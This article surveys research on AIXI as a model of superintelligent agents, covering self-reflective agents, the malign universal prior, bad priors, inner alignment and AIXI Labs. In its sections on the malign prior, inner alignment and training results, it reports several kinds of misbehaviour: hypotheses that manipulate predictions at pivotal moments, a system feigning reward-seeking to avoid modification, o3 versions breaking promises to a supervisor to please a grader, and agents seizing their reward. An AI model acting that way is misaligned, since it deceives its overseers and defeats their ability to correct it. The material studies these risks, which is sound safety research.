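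The percepts include the rewards, so the two agents also have the same expected reward. Wyeth concludes that hardened AIXI deals optimally with any computable corruption of its actions. But the same proof works for every policy that doesn't randomise, including bad ones. The theorem turns action corruption into the ordinary problem of learning an unknown environment. If μ and *f* are computable, μ<sub>f</sub> is one of AIXI's hypotheses, but an unlucky prior may still keep AIXI from learning it.

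The claim about the anvil rests on a further, informal argument. Before giving the agent powerful motors, engineers show it data about the outside world and tamper with its hardware in harmless ways. The agent can see its own movements, so it notices when they differ from its choices. The tampering obeys the laws of physics, so a hypothesis that combines those laws with a physical account of the tampering is fairly simple and gains weight. Such a hypothesis predicts that a falling anvil would permanently corrupt the agent's actions, perhaps with zero reward from then on. The agent then avoids anvils, although it still can't represent the idea that its choices come from its hardware.

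Wyeth expects that in normal operation such an agent will believe its choices matter rather than see itself as a spectator, even though the physics of its hardware produces the same movements anyway. The agent knows its own choices exactly, but predicting them from physics is very hard, so the hypothesis that its choices matter makes better predictions except during tampering.

Xia had already proposed a training phase of harmless tampering, with a magnet held to a fuse so that AIXI could watch its arm slow down. Wyeth adds a definition under which AIXI can learn from the experience. The theorem doesn't cover Bensinger's further worry about memory, because hardened AIXI recalculates its choices from stored percepts and assumes that these are intact. Bensinger also complained that AIXI can't infer from damage to other minds that the same could happen to it. Wyeth concedes something close to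 this, that hardened AIXI may be able to learn that it is physical only from interference with itself, and perhaps not from observing that computers exist, but he is unsure whether this would matter in practice. Fox's entry now mentions that a careful redefinition like Wyeth's may patch the anvil problem in practice.

Commenters objected to the comparison with humans, arguing that people avoid injury because it hurts. One noted that people who feel no pain lose limbs to untreated sores or jump off roofs to impress friends. Wyeth agreed that it would be sensible to give the agent a pain signal by lowering its reward when its body is at risk, but he didn't think a sufficiently capable hardened agent would need one. Another reader doubted that anyone could explain to AIXI what "its body" is, since AIXI starts out considering every possible physics. Wyeth replied that nobody has to explain this,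 because engineers must choose a source of reward anyway, and sensors in a robot's body can lower the reward long before the agent understands what they measure. The reader accepted this. In another discussion, Wyeth granted that ordinary AIXI would probably destroy itself eventually if it became powerful enough to plan around its pain signals.

A third objection, from a commenter, remains open. An agent can predict fairly well what happens if it loses computing power, but not what a version of itself ten times as capable would do. Wyeth had hoped that an approximation given more computing power would treat its earlier, poorer choices as corrupted, and so learn to seek more computing power. He couldn't prove this because the approximations may not converge in a stable way.

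### Predicting actions and percepts together

Hardened AIXI's choices still come from outside every hypothesis. When Wyeth first started working with Hutter, he believed that applying Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts would solve this more directly. The agent would then predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Researchers generally assumed that this fails, but Wyeth could find no solid proof, so he and Hutter investigated.

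Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the mixture may not contain a hypothesis that correctly describes the full sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter therefore asked whether the agent would still learn to predict its percepts in the worst case, where an adversary picks the actions.

In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, each action is a single bit and the percept is a copy of it. If a ten-bit program expresses this rule, ordinary AIXI's mixture gives the correct percepts a probability of at least 1/1,024, however many steps have passed. They used a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to prove that, for some sequences of actions, the corresponding probability under the joint mixture falls towards zero.

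This can happen because a hypothesis's weight now depends on how well it predicts actions as well as percepts. Suppose one hypothesis contains the copying rule but gives every action probability 1/2. A second gives the actual actions probability 0.9 and the correct percepts only 0.6. Each step multiplies the first weight by 0.5 and the second by 0.54, so the second hypothesis eventually outweighs the first, even though it predicts percepts worse. Combining the second hypothesis's action predictions with the copying rule would produce a hypothesis that outweighs both. But this requires the second hypothesis's conditional probabilities, which may not be lower semicomputable, so the mixture may not include the combined hypothesis.

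With Solomonoff's normalization, the predicted probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this positive result extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the damaging actions itself, so the common belief that it fails remains unproven. Wyeth and Hutter think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to keep the actions outside the hypotheses.

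Fallenstein and colleagues instead used reflective oracles to put the agent and its hypotheses on the same level of computability. A halting oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, so a predictor that relies on one is not among its own hypotheses. A reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that consult it. Each query specifies a program and a probability threshold. The oracle answers yes if the program's probability of printing a 1 is above the threshold and no if it is below, and may answer at random if the two are equal.

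The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules permit a random answer at that probability.

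A program with such an oracle can compute conditional probabilities directly, so the hypothesis missing from the copying example becomes available. Wyeth and Hutter add that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which gives the reflective version of AIXI an anytime algorithm. However, different oracles satisfy the definition and may give different agents, and none is the obvious choice.

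Agents with a reflective oracle can also model their equals, which matters in game theory. Players who learn about each other by Bayesian updating can go wrong if their priors rule out the strategies the others use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies for players whose priors are over that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) used reflective oracles to construct such a class in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

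### Self-reflective AIXI

In July 2025 Wyeth combined these ideas in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and percepts together, and chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\ \Big|\ a_1e_1\cdots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}\,a\Big]$$

where ξ now covers the agent's own actions too. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future step, because AIXI assumes it will choose well each time. This formula has only one. The agent picks its current action and predicts the later ones from experience.

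Outside the radioactive room, the agent predicts that it would lift the barrel 60 per cent of the time and drop it otherwise. Going in is therefore worth −2, so it stays out without having to recalculate its past. If the radiation flipped every choice, the agent would do worse than hardened AIXI. Its history records only the actions that occur, so once inside it would choose "lift" and drop the barrel every time. Wyeth considers this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should say which action we want if we have control. His argument that the agent learns the right values also assumes that the interference has some chance of producing every action, which gives the agent the variety of experience it needs.

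The one-step rule comes from *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023). Its agent, Self-AIXI, keeps one mixture for its environment and another for its own policy. Wyeth showed that with a reflective oracle, the separate and joint mixtures differ by at most a constant factor. Therefore, if Self-reflective AIXI is separate from its environment, it can learn that it is. In December 2025, Wyeth linked to a paper by another team that had independently arrived at a joint distribution in which agents can predict each other.

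An agent that predicts its own actions may doubt that it will act well later. This doubt keeps the robot out of the radioactive room, but it can also make an agent pass up a better outcome. Wyeth illustrates this with an agent on an island that would like to reach the next one. It can easily swim there, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.9, crossing 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it jumps. Self-reflective AIXI jumps only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that it will swim. If it is less sure, it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

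Wyeth tried to show that enough self-trust solves the problem. His theorem concerned a deterministic environment and an agent whose beliefs give at least 1 − δ of their weight to the truth that this agent is acting in this environment. He claimed that for every ε, a small enough δ would bring the agent's expected reward within ε of the best possible. He has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumed that the agent correctly values actions it never takes, but the agent may underestimate them.

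In the island example, suppose that the agent gives 99 per cent of the weight to the true hypothesis and in fact stays put. The true hypothesis then gives jumping probability zero, so it contributes nothing to the agent's prediction of what would follow a jump. That prediction comes entirely from the remaining 1 per cent, and if those hypotheses imply that the agent would sink, it stays. It loses 0.1 compared with the best policy, however small the weight on those hypotheses becomes. Wyeth doesn't believe the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a special "cooperative" oracle might repair it.

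The next post in the sequence retells the same mathematics as the story of a human life. A newborn has a stream of experiences and notices that some parts of it tend to come before better ones. These become its actions, whereas the formal model fixes in advance which parts are actions. The child learns that it controls its hand, and learns to walk by trusting that it will still want to take the next step a moment later. As a young adult, it departs from its plans when drunk or short of sleep, which corresponds to action corruption, and it learns to avoid situations where this is likely. Wyeth also cites a rough proof that a careful person ends up following nearly the policy they would most prefer, which is what the broken theorem was meant to establish. By the end, the narrator still has no good way to predict a future self who has become smarter.

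In August 2025 Chiang and Wyeth found another use for reflective oracles in work on "sleeping experts", which make predictions only some of the time. They proved that the reflective version of Solomonoff induction does almost as well as any series of experts taking turns. Its total extra surprise is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the experts and the times of the switches. They did not prove that the ordinary version fails at this, and MIRI researchers apparently already knew of the connection, according to a note added in February 2026.

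### Limited computing power

A real agent is smaller than its world and can't compute everything that happens there. Wyeth had hoped to address this within the theory too, and imagined an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, he gives up on the idea and credits Demski with convincing him. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad and never has to decide what is worth thinking about, so a theory of its behavior can't directly explain how a limited agent should use such tools or make such decisions. Wyeth still thinks studying approximations of AIXI may help.

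Wyeth admits that the remaining question, how an agent with unlimited computing power should act when it is part of its world, may not be well defined. Any agent inside a computationally limited universe is limited too, so he could end up with a "theory of nothing". We could study agents with more and more computing power and look for a limit, but the limit may depend on how fast the agent grows relative to its world. Some of the problems, however, don't depend on computing power. For example, radiation can flip a robot's choices no matter how fast it thinks.

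By February 2026, Wyeth had written in the comments on *We are confused about agency* that he saw no reason to expect a neat theory of limited agents, and that different models might suit different aspects of agency. A commenter replied that flaws in a theory usually point to a better one, and that a correct theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited agents as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth answered that any such theory would have to meet this condition, but that this isn't evidence that one exists.

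## Answering critics and making the case to safety researchers

In January 2025 Wyeth gathered the common objections to AIXI in one post and replied to each. He first titled the replies as rebuttals to nearly all criticisms, but later called that title "a drastic overstatement", changed "rebuttals" to "responses", and wrote that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. In a March 2026 post he argues for the theory to AI safety researchers, after warning that his career gives him a reason to think well of it.

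In the earlier post, Wyeth also proposes AIXI as the natural shared starting point for agent foundations. He worries that the field has split into separate approaches, most with their own mathematical tools, but nearly everyone in it knows AIXI a little and borrows from the theory for intuition. He would like critics to prove theorems about AIXI's failures, as complexity theorists do about the obstacles in their own field. If AIXI models superintelligence well in some settings and badly in others, we should learn something about alignment from knowing exactly where it fails.

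Self-improvement is his main example. AIXI is already optimal by definition, so the model doesn't cover systems that improve themselves. Wyeth wants to delay such systems, so he would like a proof that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves, and an account of the minimal conditions under which a system can. One reader objected that he had discussed systems below and above human level but skipped those at about human level, where teams of artificial engineers could design their own successors. Wyeth answered that this would be much more likely to go well if people had aligned human-level agents first. By March 2026 he was describing self-improvement as mostly faster software engineering, which is close to what the reader described.

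Another commenter pointed out that a theorem about AIXI doesn't automatically hold for its approximations, and that each transfer needs its own proof. Wyeth agreed that he should address this. The need for these proofs is a drawback of his proposal, since any system anyone can build is at best an approximation of AIXI.

Wyeth is less patient with objections from decision theory. Soares argued that AIXI couldn't bargain with someone who can read its code, because it has no notion of its code being visible. Wyeth thinks such situations almost never occur, and notes that a person in a brain scanner would do badly too. Yudkowsky favors functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its reasoning, and warns that others could exploit an agent that doesn't use it. Wyeth replies that a superintelligence could anticipate this and keep its code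 secret or build a better successor. He also suspects that ordinary causal reasoning is enough if the adversary predicts the agent by simulating it, because the agent can't tell whether it is in the simulation.

### The malign prior

The universal distribution *M* gives shorter programs more weight, regardless of how long they take to run, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can have a lot of weight. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that intelligent life might evolve in such a universe, realise that people elsewhere use *M* to make decisions, and try to manipulate *M*'s predictions.

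Wyeth calls the universe with the predictor Predictoria and the one with the manipulators Adversaria. The inhabitants of Adversaria simulate Predictoria's history up to an important decision and then interfere. For example, they might punish every simulated person who refuses to build a certain machine. If these simulations have enough weight in *M*, a predictor in the real Predictoria will forecast the punishment, and an agent that trusts the forecast will build the machine.

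In his first reply, Wyeth complained that nobody had proved any of this ("please I am begging you to prove theorems"). A hypothesis gains weight only by predicting observations, so the argument works only if the predictor gives serious weight to being in a simulation, and he thought the simulation just added complexity to ordinary physics. Different simulators might also interfere at different times and in different directions. Any usable approximation of *M* would have trouble predicting their actions, a point he credits to the blogger nostalgebraist, who wrote *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Every observation that fits ordinary physics also counts against interference.

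Wei Dai responded by comparing program lengths. Write *K*(*x*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *x*, and *K*(*x*|*y*) for its length when *y* is given. Assume that both universes have the same laws of physics *P* but different starting conditions, IC<sub>P</sub> and IC<sub>A</sub>. To predict what someone in Predictoria will observe, a program also needs a pointer, Ptr, to the right place. The lengths for the real Predictoria and for one simulation are then

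$$K(P)+K(\mathrm{IC}_P\mid P)+K(\mathrm{Ptr}_P\mid\cdots)$$

$$K(P)+K(\mathrm{IC}_A\mid P)+K(\mathrm{Ptr}_{\mathrm{Sim}}\mid\cdots)$$

The simulators and their machines arise when the program runs the laws of physics forward, so they don't appear in the second line. Wei Dai concluded that each simulation has about as much weight as the real Predictoria, so a trillion of them would dominate the predictions.

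That depends on the length of the pointers. Suppose everything before the pointer takes 400 bits in both cases, and the pointer to the real planet takes 60. Picking out one of a trillion simulations takes about 40 bits. If locating the whole group takes only 20 more, each simulation has as much weight as the real planet, and together they outweigh it a trillion to one. If locating the group takes 60 bits, all the simulations together only equal the real planet. The number of simulations cancels out because a single one in the same location wouldn't need the extra 40 bits. Wyeth later made much the same point to another commenter, saying that running a trillion simulations doesn't multiply their weight by a trillion.

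By early April 2025 he had written *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. He had assumed that if *M* assigns simulations substantial probability, we should too, so no attack is involved. Conversations at a conference, above all with Sam Eisenstat, persuaded him that *M* makes a mistake here that we wouldn't. We know that the predictor is part of our universe. *M* doesn't include that assumption, so under *M* the observations could come from the inside of a star, and a hypothesis has to use bits to point to a robot's sensors. The people of Adversaria simulate only places where someone makes decisions, so part of the pointing takes no extra bits. The argument then depends on whether specifying Adversaria's physics takes fewer bits than this saves. Wyeth couldn't tell, but he argued that Adversaria's advantage can't be large.

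He also expects the threat to fade, because simulators would interfere at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions, and these become rare over time. Fewer than 2<sup>20</sup> programs are shorter than 20 bits, so among the first 2<sup>40</sup> moments, fewer than one in a million has a description that short. But the learning is slow, and fear of interference could influence important decisions for many years.

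Adversaria would also have to be simple, evolve life fairly quickly, have enormous computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Wyeth now considers the argument plausible, in the sense that it has no obvious logical flaw. He guesses that *M* isn't malign in practice, and he doesn't know whether the question matters for alignment.

In the comments, one reader suggested limiting the length and running time of the programs, which makes the mixture computable and keeps a bound on its total error. Another replied that a hypothesis with its own goals could predict well for years and then make a few false predictions when they mattered most. The error bound doesn't rule this out. A bound of 1,000 bits, for example, allows a hundred predictions that each give the true outcome a probability of only 1/1,024, at any time. This version of the worry doesn't require other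 universes, only a predictor that searches many programs and finds one with its own goals.

### Bad priors

Wyeth now regards the malign prior as a needlessly complicated case of a simpler problem, which is that a bad prior can stop an agent from exploring. In 2015, Leike and Hutter constructed a universal machine that gives most of the weight to the hypothesis that any departure from a particular policy leads to zero reward forever. They proved that with this prior, AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects at least a little reward from it, even if the policy is to repeat one action.

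For example, suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while exploring leads either to a reward of 1 at every step from then on or to a trap that gives 0 forever. The agent believes in the trap with probability 60 per cent. If we scale the discount factors to sum to one, playing safe is worth 0.5 and exploring is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so the agent plays safe. The safe action gives the same reward whether or not there is a trap, so the agent's belief stays at 60 per cent and it never explores, even if there is no trap.

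This result depends on the trap being permanent. If a bad result lasted only one step, after which the agent could go back to the safe action, exploring would be worth 0.7 − 0.3*w*, where *w* is the share of the total discount weight on the first step. That exceeds 0.5 when *w* is below two thirds. The result also depends on the programming language. In a language where every program for the trap is one bit longer, the odds of a trap drop from 60:40 to 30:40, exploring is worth 0.57, and the agent explores.

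Some people took the theorem as the end of the AIXI research programme. Wyeth considers it a natural result, showing that the choice of universal machine encodes knowledge and that no prior represents pure ignorance. He thinks it is reasonable to refuse a gamble that looks bad, and AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it does take. Its makers can also correct it by giving it a suitable history as data. In the example, a single record of exploring and receiving 1 would disprove the trap. But this only works if someone has already explored and survived, so it is little help with the irreversible mistakes that worry safety researchers most.

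### How much of the agent can we see?

In March 2026 Wyeth compared AIXI with other approaches to AI safety by what he calls access level, meaning how much of an agent's internals a theory assumes we can read or change. Researchers working on debate, in which a weaker judge listens to two stronger systems argue, mostly set incentives from outside. Singular learning theory covers the fine structure of a network as it learns. Wyeth worries that this is too fine-grained, because even someone who understood deep learning completely would have to know which way of generalising to aim for. Researchers studying natural latents start with little access and try to gain more by finding the concepts a model uses.

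The theory of AIXI is somewhere in between. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and by Rice's theorem no general method can determine from a program's code what it will do. Even if we had all the hypotheses, we couldn't reliably tell what AIXI believes about, say, human beings. But we can use its predictions, and we know that it plans for reward. Wyeth argues that we are in roughly the same position with modern AI. A pretrained language model is close to a black box that gives probabilities, and developers then train it further with rewards.

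Wyeth places AIXI halfway between the thinking of researchers in the MIRI tradition, who reason about agents far more capable than any that exist, and that of machine-learning researchers, who reason about systems that learn from data. AIXI learns and searches like present systems but is powerful enough to model a superintelligence. Wyeth says that safety researchers may reasonably plan for engineers to provide a usable predictive model, or a system that optimizes only for short-term feedback, but that they shouldn't plan on finding an object labelled "human values" inside a network.

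The comparison is weakest for AI trained with rewards, which is where AI has changed most. This training produces a policy, a set of dispositions to act, without a separate planner that anyone can inspect. Wyeth grants that his framework may therefore assume more access to a system's planning than we have.

### Inner alignment

A commenter who likes AIXI raised the most serious objection to using it for safety. The model assumes its makers can give the agent any utility function they want, so it leaves out inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on.

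Wyeth's long reply begins by noting that AIXI's rewards come from the environment, so it has to learn what causes them. If a false hypothesis about those causes starts with too much weight and implies that testing it would be disastrous, AIXI may believe it forever. It would still be maximising expected reward, but to an observer it would look like an agent with the wrong goal.

He then turned to trained systems. Alex Turner has argued that reward is not their "optimization target", because rewards shape what a system does without necessarily making it want reward. Wyeth expects developers to run systems on tasks that last for weeks and to keep training them as they work, so a competent system could tell how well it is doing. He described three ways it might still stop pursuing reward. Deployment might remove the mechanism that turned rewards into changes to the system. A superintelligence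 might think about itself in a new way and lose interest in reward, but keep earning it to avoid being modified. Or the system might have cared all along about a proxy that correlated with reward until circumstances changed.

Discussions with Michael Cohen, who has spent most of his career on safety in the AIXI setting, made Wyeth take the last two stories less seriously. Wyeth argued that training rewards a system for getting reward, and for almost nothing else, across a very wide range of tasks, so a system that generalises well enough to be dangerous should also generalise its pursuit of reward. He asked why a change of date that altered its goals wouldn't also ruin its abilities. He wasn't convinced there was a problem, but he didn't want anyone to proceed as if there were none. Cohen commented that researchers first conceived of inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, and that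 he doesn't expect it in highly advanced agents.

However, an agent can remain capable when its environment changes and still pursue the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. If the coin were moved, the agent would run as well as before, but running right would no longer lead it to the coin. Wyeth's argument therefore depends on training being varied enough to rule out such proxy goals.

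### What training has produced so far

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, their co-author Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from cheating for reward. An agent that spins in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game exploits its reward without knowing what a reward is. A model that avoids cheating only because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

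Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards honesty, and the other described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time with the task-first grader and 24 per cent with the honesty grader. For a late version, the rates were 87 and 9 per cent, which widened the gap from 16 points to 78.

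On 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during the run. Choices between other authorities changed little. This supports Wyeth's claim about the direction of training, but these models are still far from AIXI. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 acted to please the grader in only 39 to 42 per cent of cases.

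The measure also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect another goal. Wyeth's story about a superintelligence that has lost interest in reward involves the second kind, so the experiment gives him no reason to dismiss it. A pure reward-seeker wouldn't be safe either. Højmark and colleagues expect it to behave badly where nobody is grading it, and Wyeth agrees that an AI that faithfully pursues reward is dangerous by default.

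In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to repeat the finding by applying the method to Olmo 3, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its training on automatically checked tasks. Reward-seeking may need more training than Olmo received, or more varied training, but we can't tell from this result.

One theoretical reason to think variety matters is that a habit suited to one environment earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader wants earns reward everywhere. In a made-up example, reward-seeking starts out 2<sup>30</sup> times rarer than each specialised habit, and whatever works in an environment doubles ten times during training there. With one environment, both grow equally and reward-seeking stays rare. With four, reward-seeking becomes as common as each habit, and with five it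 is 1,024 times as common. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which enough diversity similarly makes up for a very low starting probability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers want to use such measurements to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

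But training can also spread traits that it doesn't reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple simulated policy in which reward depends only on the quality of an action. A second, unrewarded trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. Suppose half of a model's answers have some mannerism, and those succeed 60 per cent of the time against 40 per cent for the rest. If training reweights answers by their success, the mannerism's share rises to 60 per cent after one round and 69 per cent after two. A proxy goal could spread the same way, so a system rewarded for "almost nothing else" may still come to care about other things. Varied training helps only if it breaks the correlation between the proxy goal and the rewarded behaviour.

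### AIXI Labs

Wyeth now pursues this case at AIXI Labs, where he is executive director, Hutter is research director and Ebtekar is founding research scientist. They want to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence could be catastrophic. They also want to adapt safety methods for AIXI variants, many of them inspired by Cohen's work, to agents based on language models.

In the July 2026 announcement, Wyeth provisionally takes the "modest stance" that no model simpler than AIXI can express everything that makes a superintelligence hard to align. Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes there are no permanent traps, but he thinks the central question is how an agent can learn to act for us without falling into a trap or corrupting the process that teaches it. AIXI Labs also believes that agents that keep learning over long periods become more like some version of AIXI as they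 grow more powerful, but concedes that this claim needs more rigor.

One commenter accepted that theorists could define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to think that real systems are on that path. Developers use reward to signal the behavior they want, while AIXI treats reward as the thing to maximise. On this view, such agents predictably seize control of their reward because the problem they solve doesn't require them to act on what the signal is meant to convey. The commenter thought the real problem was closer to an assistance game, in which an agent has to work out what a person wants. Developers already give rewards over short episodes to models pretrained on human text. The commenter argued that this works fairly well because it keeps the signal easy to interpret, and would move to longer tasks only if that remained true.

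Nobody in the discussion answered this directly. The o3 results count against the optimistic part, since that run made the model more likely to follow the grader against its developers. The failed replication on Olmo supports the commenter. The modest stance is also hard to defend here, because a model that takes reward as given leaves out what the reward was meant to communicate. Wyeth and Hutter's general utility functions don't settle that, since someone still has to choose one.

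Another commenter asked what would happen if the lab found an AIXI variant that worked, given that such systems are "sociopathic" by construction. Someone on the lab's side replied that it studies safety arguments for theoretical variants and isn't trying to build approximations. The commenter pointed out that any real system would have to be an approximation. The answer was that the lab would, if anything, recommend against training language models to be more like AIXI.

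In a further reply, the writer conceded that the worry had some basis. People who had thought hard about AIXI or agent foundations arguably played key roles at the companies that scaled up AI, and a startup called Q Labs wants to build AIXI outright. But the writer thought that only useless alignment research is completely free of this risk, and that engineers usually achieve new capabilities before anyone can explain them. In its announcement, AIXI Labs defends publishing openly on the bleaker ground that superintelligence will probably arrive too soon for the lab's research to speed up capabilities.
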